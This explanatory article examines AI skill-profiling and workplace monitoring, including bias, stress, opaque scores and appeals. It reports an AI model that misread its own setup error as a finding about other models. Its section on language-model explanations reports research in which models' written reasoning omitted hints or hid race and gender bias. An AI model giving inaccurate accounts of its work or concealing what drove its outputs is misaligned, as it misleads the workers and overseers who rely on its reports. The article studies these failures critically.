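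An evaluator can also mistake missing evidence for missing ability. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found an example in October 2026 when it tested AI models on its own work, using 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a trial of other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch AI later tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

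GPT-6 Astra made its mistake while assessing other AI systems, but software that profiles workers could make the same mistake about people whose work is hard to record. Joan's phone calls add nothing to her profile and leave her less time to close tickets, which do add to it. In a care home, an employee may spend an hour calming a frightened resident and leave one line in the log, while a colleague who spends that hour updating medication records leaves dozens.

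Even a formula that looks careful can underrate part-time workers. A handful of tickets is weak evidence, so a sensible system might pull each person's average towards the company average until it has more. Suppose it does this by adding five imaginary tickets to everyone's record, each with the average difficulty grade of 2. A full-time engineer has ten real tickets graded 4, and an equally good half-time engineer has five. The full-time engineer's average becomes 3.3, while the half-time engineer's becomes 3.0.

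- The full-time engineer's level is (5 × 2 + 10 × 4) / 15, or about 3.3.
- The half-time engineer's level is (5 × 2 + 5 × 4) / 10, or 3.0.

The formula makes good statistical sense and doesn't include working hours, but it would still place the part-timer lower every quarter. It pulls weak performers up towards the average, but that doesn't help a skilled part-timer who wants a promotion.

Leave has a stronger effect. The models in *BiasLab* described candidates with career gaps as equally capable. Those answers would not help a parent returning from leave if the software, like People Skills, ignores everything they did beforehand.

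In Europe, women work part-time and take long parental leave much more often than men, so these effects can produce a gender gap in scores even if the software has no information about gender. The name-swapping test from the call-centre study would not reveal this gap, because changing "Joan" to "John" throughout her tickets would not add the missing phone calls.

An employer can reduce the problem by comparing output per hour worked and excluding periods of leave. The software could also show how much evidence it is using, so that a returning parent's profile reads "not enough recent work to judge" instead of showing a low level. To assess mentoring and care, the employer would have to ask the people who received the help.

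### Are human managers any better?

Employers can reply, with good reason, that human appraisals are infrequent, noisy and biased too. In call centres, reviewers typically listen to less than 5% of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan and colleagues. If a worker handles 400 calls in a quarter and gets 10% of them wrong, a reviewer who listens to 20 at random has a 12% chance of hearing no bad calls and a 13% chance of hearing at least four. Two equally good workers could therefore receive very different ratings. Software that reads all 400 transcripts removes that element of luck.

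Managers also disagree about the same person. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of 4,492 managers by their bosses, peers, subordinates and themselves. Rater effects, meaning the habits of the person giving the rating, accounted for more than half of the variation in scores (62% in one group of managers and 53% in the other). The performance of the person being rated accounted for 21% and 25%. The companies collected these ratings for staff development, and the results may differ for ratings that decide pay.

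Human bias is also well documented, especially in hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent employers fictitious résumés under different names. Applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An employer can at least test a language model for this kind of bias by running it on thousands of edited transcripts, which is hard to do with a manager.

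Studies have compared human and AI ratings directly, but they don't show whether the AI ratings are accurate. In the call-centre study, the four models mentioned earlier disagreed with the human labels on about one answer in five. Random guesses would have disagreed on about half, because the researchers balanced the questions between yes and no answers. But they treated the human labels as correct, so the comparison could not have shown the models to be more accurate than people. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's judgements of chatbot conversations agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the judgements were correct, because people and models can make the same mistakes.

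The employers' reply is most convincing where the records are nearly complete and the question is narrow, such as whether a call-centre worker confirmed a customer's address. It is weaker for a general judgement of someone's skill. Joan's manager may know about the phone calls, or can ask. Different managers also make different mistakes, so an employee whom one manager underrates may do better under another. If a company uses the same software in every department, the software will make the same mistakes about an employee under each new manager.

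Combining a manager's assessment with the software's doesn't automatically cancel their errors. If the software reads an unfair coaching note the manager wrote, it may agree with the manager because of that note. The manager may then take the agreement as confirmation. To get an independent second opinion, the employer would have to withhold earlier notes from the software, at least for its first rating.

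An employer could find out whether the software or its managers judge skills more accurately by giving a few hundred employees practical tests, marked by examiners who have not seen the profiles. It could compare the marks with the software's levels and the managers' ratings, and check whether the errors of either fall more heavily on part-timers, second-language writers or any other group. None of the studies above did this for People Skills, TechWolf's software or any other skill profiler in commercial use, so they do not independently validate any such product.

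## What does constant monitoring do to workers?

An employer has to watch workers closely to profile them, and this monitoring affects them even if the profile is accurate. It can expose private information, push people to work faster, cause stress, and make them reluctant to speak openly or organise. Researchers have studied these effects mainly with older tools such as scanners and call-centre software, so applying the results to AI agents requires inference.

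### Loss of privacy

Records of work often contain things that are none of the employer's business. Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at a US college, found that an administrator was reading her students' essays, and her comments on them, through the college's learning software. The students had written about abuse, eating disorders and family trauma. According to *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), a colleague printed out Anaya's comments and criticised their casual tone. A few months later the college did not renew her contract, though she doesn't know exactly why.

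The college already had the essays in its system, so it did not need to buy a monitoring tool for this. Employers often hold such records for good reasons. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) lists protection against phishing and harassment among the purposes of email surveillance. But an employer that stores everyone's email to catch phishing can later use the same archive to assess its staff.

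*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) ranks monitoring of thoughts, feelings and bodily signals as the most intrusive kind, and gives the content of personal email as an example. Monitoring of a person's body or location comes next, followed by measures of the task itself, such as typing speed.

The data can also leave the company. Researchers from Vanderbilt, Northeastern and the University of California at Berkeley tested nine widely used monitoring products, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. According to Northeastern University, they signed up as an employer, set up each product for workers, logged in as an employee and captured the data the software sent to other companies.

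All nine monitoring products examined in *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) passed on identifying details such as names and email addresses. The paper reports 121 instances, 76 involving managers' accounts and 45 involving those of other workers. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were among the recipients. The products also sent details of online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains, including one owned by the Russian search company Yandex. Three of the nine could track a worker's precise location while the app ran in the background, potentially even after the worker had clocked out.

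An employer may not know that this is happening. heise online's *Study shows* points out that developers often build ready-made components into their apps, and that some of these, such as the free crash-reporting tool Firebase Crashlytics, send data to Google by default. Only two of the nine companies named any outside recipients in their public policies, and both left some out. Data brokers can use an email address to look up someone's home address and phone number. The investigation shows where the data went, but does not establish that anybody used it that way.

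### Faster work

Monitoring speeds up work when people know that a pause will count against them. The best-documented case is Amazon's US warehouses, though the main sources are disputed. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, draws on 135 interviews with workers and on documents from them and from Amazon. Amazon calls the report one-sided and notes that 135 people are about 0.018% of its US frontline workforce. The interviewees were not a random sample, so their accounts are better evidence of how the measures work than of how common the worst experiences are.

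| Measure | What the software records | Examples from the Senate report |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks completed per hour | Up to 450 items for workers taking goods from storage; 600 packages on a heat-sealing machine |
| "Takt time" | Seconds between one scan and the next | An average of 13 seconds or less for one worker, 7 for another |
| Idle time | Time away from the workstation software, or logged in but inactive | Starts to count at 30 minutes in total without a valid reason |

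A worker who must handle 600 packages an hour has six seconds for each, and handles 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. The worker with the 13-second limit said that his average included the time he spent stretching, going to the toilet or dealing with a broken machine. If he takes a five-minute toilet break, he has to average just under 12 seconds for the rest of that hour to stay within the limit.

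Workers can also see how they compare with their colleagues. One manager messaged a packer that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked 8th out of 63. The committee found that when workers can't keep up, automated systems start disciplinary procedures that can end in dismissal. The French data protection authority has fined Amazon over similar scanner measures, and several US states now require warehouse employers to disclose their quotas.

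Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, and that the vast majority of workers meet them. This keeps the expectations realistic, but could also raise them. If slower workers speed up because they fear discipline, the team's results improve, and the next expectations can be higher.

The committee and Amazon also disagree about injuries. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The second gap is larger because the industry average includes Amazon's many warehouses.

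Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses with those of employers with more than 1,000 staff. It also reports that between 2019 and 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. Deliveries got faster over the same period, which Amazon credits to keeping products closer to customers. Its injury rate could have fallen this much and still be higher than its competitors'. Delivery speed is also a poor measure of how many items each worker handles in an hour. Comparisons between companies can't separate the effect of pace from differences in what people lift or how carefully employers record injuries.

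In 2020 an Amazon team called Project Soteria studied two temporary pandemic policies, a pause in discipline for slow work and more time off. According to the committee, the team found that both reduced the risk of injury and asked to keep them, but senior leaders refused because of possible effects on productivity. Amazon says that its economists found the analysis flawed and that it never used the analysis. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, so it is hard to attribute a fall in injuries to either policy.

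A second team, Project Elderwand, looked for a safe limit in 2021. It estimated that workers who take items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item takes one movement, a worker handling 350 items an hour would pass that limit after about five and a half hours. The committee says Amazon rejected the limit after testing its impact on "customer experience". Amazon says the project tested forced breaks and found them ineffective.

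A regulator has also tried to prove the link between pace and injury. In March 2022, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries fined Amazon $60,000 after inspectors judged that 10 of the 12 processes they evaluated created a serious risk of injury (*Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, 2022). Amazon contested this and other citations, and a judge dismissed all four in 2024. He found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs at the warehouses, according to the trade association Washington Retail (*Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe*, 2024).

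The state's appeals board upheld the decision, and the regulator planned to go to superior court, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial*. The judge ruled only that the state lacked proof, which is weaker than finding that the pace is safe. Still, he heard weeks of testimony from both sides, so his decision is a serious reason not to treat the link as settled.

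Professionals also face time pressure from monitoring. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, told Bussewitz that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long. Many of her patients had several chronic conditions and some needed an interpreter, but the time records didn't include these reasons for the extra minutes.

### Stress

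Duong said the pressure left her feeling "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless", and she eventually went on medical leave. Psychologists often explain such cases by comparing the demands of a job with workers' control over it. Monitoring can add to the demands, especially when it comes with a target. Workers who can choose when to take a break or how to do a task may cope with this, while those without that freedom stay tense.

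Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have tested how monitoring relates to stress and other outcomes. A 2020 draft by Ravid and colleagues covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table shows correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

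| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (draft) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples) | 0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples) | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Performance, all kinds | 0.05 (37 samples) | −0.01 (32 samples) |
| Harmful behaviour, such as idling or mistreating colleagues | Not reported separately | 0.09 (11 samples) |

Both analyses link monitoring to more stress, and neither shows a clear overall gain in performance. The draft of Ravid and colleagues' analysis reported a small gain of 0.11 in how well people carried out their core tasks, but the final version reports no evidence that monitoring improves performance. This weakens employers' usual reason for monitoring, which is to improve performance.

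The effects are small on average. Suppose a study has equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers, and their stress scores follow a bell curve. If the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would report more stress than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, this rises to about 61%, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. But the effects vary a lot between workplaces. In Siegel and colleagues' stress studies, the standard deviation of the true effects (0.18) was larger than the average effect, so monitoring is probably associated with much more stress in some workplaces and slightly less in others.

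Laboratory studies may also pull the average down. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no job to lose if they were slow. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in the laboratory studies (0.00), but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. The workplace studies are more realistic, but few were experiments, so it is harder to tell whether monitoring caused the stress. Half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier.

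More recently, Eurofound used the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey to compare employees who said software managed or monitored their tasks, hours or performance with those who reported no such software. Of the three uses, performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. People in strained jobs, where the demands exceed the support and freedom available, reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement if software also monitored their performance. The combined effect was slightly larger than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. Automated scheduling, by contrast, was associated with slightly better outcomes for people in strained jobs.

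Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found a similar pattern in AIM-WORK, a separate survey of all 27 EU countries. Algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress, and the results tended to be worse for workers subject to several practices at once. The associations with reduced discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed how and how fast people worked. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, which uses the same survey, finds the harms concentrated in central and eastern Europe and mostly neutral results in the west. Working conditions or the way employers use the software probably matter too, since software alone should cause harm in both regions.

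These surveys show that monitoring and strain occur together, but they can't show how much of the strain the monitoring causes. A bank might monitor its complaints desk because the work there is already hectic. The staff would then report both monitoring and exhaustion even if the software did them no harm. Exhausted people may also be more likely to notice the software. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as occupation. An employer could provide firmer evidence by introducing monitoring in randomly chosen teams and comparing the change in their stress with the change in the other teams.

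### Reluctance to speak or organise

People who think a manager may read their messages have a reason to leave out criticism, awkward questions and admissions of mistakes. They may also hide things that would help the company. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein describes an experiment at a mobile-phone factory in China, where workers had been concealing quicker methods from their managers. When he put curtains around randomly chosen production lines, output on those lines rose 10% to 15%, apparently because the workers could experiment and share what they learned. The managers had been watching in person, so the result applies to electronic monitoring only by analogy.

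Organising carries a greater risk because a union campaign usually begins with a few private conversations, and a log of who messages whom could reveal them before the workers are ready to go public. Most of the evidence here is individual accounts, which cannot show how often monitoring silences people. Anaya, for example, told Bussewitz that learning about the administrator made her "quite paranoid".

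The pressure led Duong to volunteer with other pharmacists to organise a union. She spoke up hoping her colleagues would too, but few did, and her employer ended her employment after her medical leave. In Amazon's warehouses, complaints about unsafe conditions have likewise contributed to organising campaigns in several states. Monitoring can therefore give workers a reason to organise while making it riskier to do so.

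### When monitoring helps

Monitoring has some clear benefits that the averages in the meta-analyses don't show. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, studied 392 US restaurants that adopted software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour and partly because the restaurants replaced people. The paper concluded that honest workers also gained, through higher tips.

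Monitoring can also make work safer. *Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System* (Bell et al., 2017) tested devices that recorded risky driving, such as hard braking, in commercial vehicles. Warning lights in the cab alone made no significant difference, but risky driving fell significantly when supervisors also reviewed the videos with drivers and coached them. The study measured risky driving because crashes are much rarer and harder to study, so crashes may not have fallen by the same amount. Amazon says that software telling workers to store and fetch products between thigh and shoulder height has reduced the forces on their lower backs by an average of 5%. That benefit comes from directing the work and does not require scoring each worker.

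Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that call-centre workers provided better service when they were assessed more often. In an eight-month field experiment, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) monitored how airline captains used fuel. The captains saved fuel, especially when they had targets, and some of the experiment's practices also improved their job satisfaction. Unlike a packer with six seconds per package, the captains had expert knowledge and considerable freedom to choose how to save fuel.

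The purpose of monitoring seems to matter. In Ravid and colleagues' draft, monitoring for safety or administrative reasons correlated with task performance at 0.20, while monitoring without a stated purpose correlated at −0.05, too close to zero to count as a drop in performance. Workers' attitudes were most negative when they got no explanation and most positive when the purpose was training and development, but the latter result comes from only three samples and is too uncertain to rely on. A good purpose did not remove the stress in any case the researchers could test, but none of the studies of developmental monitoring had measured stress.

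Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly associated with stress and lower satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it, while the correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it. Targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. One possible explanation for the feedback results is that automatic feedback is often a running score, which reminds people all day that they are being assessed. The drivers in Bell and colleagues' study got more useful feedback, because a person showed them what had happened and discussed how to avoid it.

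Giving workers some control over monitoring also appears to help. Carroll's earlier meta-analysis of monitoring with feedback (2006) linked better performance to workers' sense that the process was fair and that they had some control over it. Ravid and colleagues found that people viewed monitoring more positively when it was less invasive and employers were open about its methods. An employer could let workers see their data before a manager does, or let them switch off recording during breaks and personal calls, though none of this would make an unreasonable quota safe.

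### What an agent could add

An AI agent that reads the content of work could change all of these effects. The following discussion is inference from the older evidence and uses Joan, the support engineer, as an example.

AI agents would make monitoring more intrusive. Counting Joan's tickets falls in the least invasive of Ravid and colleagues' groups, but reading her messages, including what she tells coworkers about her migraines, comes much closer to monitoring her thoughts and feelings. If the resulting profiles leaked, they would reveal far more than the names and email addresses in the nine-product test.

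AI agents could ease or increase the pressure to work faster. An agent that understood why Duong's appointments ran long might have spared her being questioned about the minutes, but agents could also bring warehouse-style targets to other professionals.

Stress might depend on how much the agent reveals. A warehouse worker can see the timer and knows what it measures, but Joan would not know which of her sentences will affect her profile, so she would struggle to tell when she had done enough. Showing her a score after every ticket would reduce the uncertainty, but Siegel and colleagues associate such constant feedback with more stress.

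Joan's colleague Tom would have reason to write less. If he thanked her in the team chat for help with a repair, the agent could lower its estimate of his skill, so he might thank her by phone or stop asking for help. The agent would then have less evidence about both of them, and customers might wait longer for repairs.

An agent could also make it much easier for managers to find unhappy workers. A manager once had to read thousands of messages or rely on gossip to learn who had complained about new shifts. An agent with access to those messages might answer in minutes. An employer could block such questions, as Anthropic does for union activity in its Smart Reports, but workers planning a campaign would have to trust that the block works and that nobody will remove it.

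## What happens when workers cannot see or challenge their ranking?

Joan could probably persuade her manager to correct her database level if she knew the software gave her no credit for Tom's three hardest repairs. But she may see only a level of 2.0, or nothing.

### Secrecy, complexity and changing criteria

Sometimes the employer keeps the criteria or the data secret, so a worker can't tell whether her ranking contains a factual mistake. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes how many workers on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Taskrabbit stay available for months while invitations from clients dry up. A freelancer can't tell whether the platform has moved her down its search results or clients want less of what she offers. She might cut her prices when the problem is a rating she could have disputed.

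A model can also be too complex for anyone to follow. If Joan's employer gave her every number inside the language model that read her tickets, she still wouldn't know why it had given her a 2. She could check the facts that went in, but neither she nor her employer could trace the score back to a cause.

Frequent changes to the criteria prevent workers from learning by experience. Until May 2022, the American grocery delivery company Instacart offered orders first to the shoppers with the highest ratings, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025). Instacart then gave priority to everyone rated 4.7 or above, and in July it put those among them who had completed the most deliveries first. A shopper who turned down awkward orders in the spring to protect a perfect rating would have found by summer that she should have accepted them. Instacart announced these changes, but when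 a company changes criteria that it never published, workers may not realise that anything is different.

An employer can end secrecy by publishing its ranking criteria, and can give workers notice before changing them. The complexity of a ranking system is harder to remove, and it matters more as employers replace simple counts with language models.

### A hidden score on a freelance platform

The best-known study of workers under a hidden score is Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021). Rahman spent more than three years studying a platform that matches freelancers with clients. He registered as a user, interviewed freelancers and clients, and read the company's messages and discussion forums.

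The platform had a practical reason for hiding its scoring rules. Its original star ratings were easy to game, and nearly everyone had close to a perfect five, so the ratings gave clients and the platform's matching software little help in choosing between freelancers. The platform introduced a new score to distinguish between freelancers and didn't reveal how it worked.

*Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Rahman, Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021) describes how a platform's scoring algorithm affected freelancers. When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some didn't change, and others fell although the freelancers knew of nothing that had gone wrong. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out the rules. Anyone who thought they understood them had trouble confirming it, because the algorithm had since changed or seemed to treat other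 people differently. The platform gave freelancers no way to appeal their scores.

Some freelancers experimented to find out what would raise their score, while others did less on the platform. Their reaction depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped. Gaskell notes in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* that people who had seen an unexplained drop and needed the income were especially anxious.

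Freelancers who depended on the platform and had lost points tried, for example, to persuade clients to deal with them off the platform, although it could suspend them for this. Those who didn't depend on it looked for other sources of work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Both responses could also hurt the company, which earned nothing from deals made off the platform and risked losing freelancers altogether.

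Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage" because workers can't predict what will count as success or when that will change. His study covers one platform and a score that predates AI agents. The platform's freelancers could try to take their clients elsewhere, which an employee like Joan usually can't do without changing jobs.

Bellesia (2023) argues in *Algorithms and their Affordances* that research has focused on the harm to workers and underestimated their ability to adapt. But some adaptations hurt the workers themselves. Freelancers in one earlier study contacted fewer clients or undervalued their own work so that the algorithm would not penalize them.

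### Hidden scores in call centres

Similar problems also affect conventional employees. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centres in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of call handlers had their voices recorded constantly. This typically included sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the emotions in a conversation.

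Some workers reported unexplained drops in their performance scores after the software was introduced. Managers and developers usually assured staff that it analysed only the technical content of a call, but many union representatives suspected that it could also penalise people for their tone, accent or neurodivergence. A call handler who loses points can't tell whether she gave the wrong information or sounded bored, so she doesn't know what to change.

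The union representatives said these scores could affect variable pay by up to 40%. If that means 40% of the variable part, a worker with a monthly bonus of £300 could lose up to £120. The representatives probably hear more about bad cases than good ones. Many managers also seemed to have a limited understanding of the algorithms, so asking them might not help.

Language models now do some of this scoring. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and probate, uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 aspects of each call, according to Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Managers receive pass and fail results, and each call gets a percentage score. Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026) reports that employees and unions are concerned about how intensive the surveillance is. The Co-op told the Guardian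 that the AI is a support tool and doesn't make decisions.

Suppose a system like this checks 50 points and weights them equally. A worker who scores 78% knows that she failed 11, but not which ones. If her employer showed her each result beside the transcript, and the system had wrongly marked her as not explaining a fee, she could point to the sentence where she explained it. Such a checklist could be easier to dispute than an older sentiment score or an AI agent's written judgement.

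*Decentering Tech in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), based on interviews with 34 call-centre workers, found that they tended to explain algorithmic management by how their organisation already worked and did not necessarily blame the technology. In the UK centres, too, staff felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

### Losing an account

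A mistake that workers can't see does the most damage when it cuts off their income. In 2023 Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had been deactivated at least once. A third of those 40 got no explanation, and over a third couldn't figure out how to appeal. Nearly half said the company eventually found they had done nothing wrong.

Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. But "nearly half" was fewer than 20 people, the sample wasn't random, and the survey relied on the workers' own accounts.

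Individual cases show how mistakes persist. In November 2020 the delivery company Shipt told Sandra C., a worker in Austin, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before the company let her back. She estimates she lost hundreds of dollars.

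Lucy M. lost her account with another delivery company, Favor, over an order she could prove she had delivered. Favor reinstated her a week later, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

Workers may not know whether software or a person made the mistake. In *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026), Gregory Hardin, a driver with high ratings, says Uber flagged his account for a login from another device and deactivated him two weeks after he bought a new phone. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) reports that a Chicago-area driver lost access after her temporary licence was wrongly marked as fraudulent. Uber said AI had not made that error.

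### Can a language model explain its own score?

Even when a scoring system is complex, Joan's manager can ask a language model why she got a 2 and get a clear answer, perhaps that her tickets involved routine faults. But nothing guarantees that the reasons in the answer are the ones that produced the score, because the model generates the answer in the same way as any other text.

Researchers at Anthropic found a simple example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together these gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it incorrectly described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

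Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models' explanations on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a professor's preferred answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

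An experiment on hiring comes closer to Joan's situation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models decide which applicants to interview. When the instructions included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12% depending on the race or gender the applicant's name suggested. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so someone checking it for discrimination would have found nothing wrong.

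These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more accurately. Nobody has run the same tests on a commercial skill profiler, so it is unknown how often its explanations mislead. Instead of asking the profiler to explain a ranking, an employer can get better evidence by changing one fact and rerunning the assessment several times, as in the experiment with edited call transcripts. If Joan's level consistently rises when someone adds her phone calls to the record, leaving them out was lowering it.

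A written explanation can still be useful if it cites particular tickets or calls, because Joan can check those herself. But she can't assume that they determined her score.

### Does human review correct mistakes?

Employers often answer complaints about opaque scores by promising that a person can review the scores. Evidence from ride-hailing and delivery platforms varies widely on how often appeals succeed.

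| Where the figures come from | Who they cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch survey, Texas | 40 workers who had experienced deactivation | Nearly half said the company cleared them |
| City data, Chicago | More than 30,000 removed drivers | Fewer than 4% reinstated |
| Civil rights group's analysis of a driver survey, New York | 154 Uber drivers who appealed | 5% reinstated |
| Independent Drivers Guild, New York | Cases opened in 2024 | 90% reinstated |
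| Uber and a union, Canada | 5,128 cases filed since January 2022 | 23% regained access |

Both New York figures come from *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025). They differ partly because they cover different drivers. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance surveyed drivers about their deactivation, and those already back at work had less reason to respond. The guild, which gets part of its funding from Uber, counts only the cases it opens, and drivers accused of crimes can't use the review panel it developed with Uber. The guild and Lyft dispute the survey. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud or safety incidents.

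The Chicago figure reported by Walk-Morris covers everyone the apps removed, and may include people who never appealed. The Canadian cases described by Uber (2026) include some account problems other than deactivation. None of these sources shows how many of the original decisions were wrong, so it is unclear whether too few workers were reinstated. A 4% reinstatement rate would be reasonable if 4% of the removals were mistakes, but far too low if half were.

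An organisation that handles many appeals can notice patterns that a single driver could not. From July 2021 to January 2023, a drivers' union ran a centre in Seattle where Uber and Lyft drivers could contest deactivations. University of Washington researchers who evaluated the centre found patterns of racial bias in which drivers lost their accounts, as Yoon-Hendricks (2023) reports in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*.

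Reviewers can also fail because they trust the software too much. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. Most felt they alone made the hiring decisions. Yet AI often wrote the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, then summarised the interviews. One recruiter said she could move applicants approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another kept full transcripts but said people very rarely looked at them.

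The recruiters volunteered for the study and described their work from memory, and Surati and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes got through. But the interviews suggest how a review can miss an error. If an AI agent summarised Joan's half-year and left out the phone calls, her manager could read the whole summary and find nothing to correct.

Experiments confirm that people defer to AI advice, even when it is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and had no stake in the result, so a manager who knows her staff might be less easily swayed.

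Overruling the software can also make things worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that used a computer-scored test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the recommendations got workers who left sooner. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It found that adding AI tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at a task, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

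Review is therefore most promising when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, as Joan's manager might. A support worker at a delivery platform who sees only the record that triggered the flag can add little, and Human Rights Watch found that such staff also have little authority to reverse a decision.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw the advice. Explanations alone worked less well. People disliked the designs that helped most, which gives employers a reason to avoid them. An employer could test its own reviews by putting deliberate mistakes into some test profiles and counting how many its managers caught.

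### What employers can disclose

Employers have reasons to keep some details secret. The platform Rahman studied hid its rules after workers had made the old ratings useless, and people who know exactly how a score works can game it more easily. A software company may have spent years developing its scoring method, which competitors could copy if every customer's staff could read it. Secrecy can also protect colleagues' privacy. Joan would need to see Tom's tickets to check his level fully, and he may not want her to.

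An employer can explain what affects a worker's ranking without publishing the whole formula. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes a public register of every algorithm that affects how workers are managed. Each entry would list the data the algorithm uses and their sources, and rate the importance of each input, if only as high, medium or low. It would also describe what authority human reviewers have and how the company trains them. If a model is too complex to describe this way, the company would have to say so and explain how it checks the results for bias. It could also publish examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs.

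For Joan, a short entry would be enough: "difficulty of tickets closed in your name, high; reopened tickets, medium; speed, low". She would see that phone calls don't count. The entry would reveal very little to a competitor. Workers would find it hard to exploit without fixing difficult faults, although they might start competing to close those tickets. Someone would need the exact weights to check the arithmetic. Privacy International suggests that collective agreements could give workers access to further information, confidentially if necessary.

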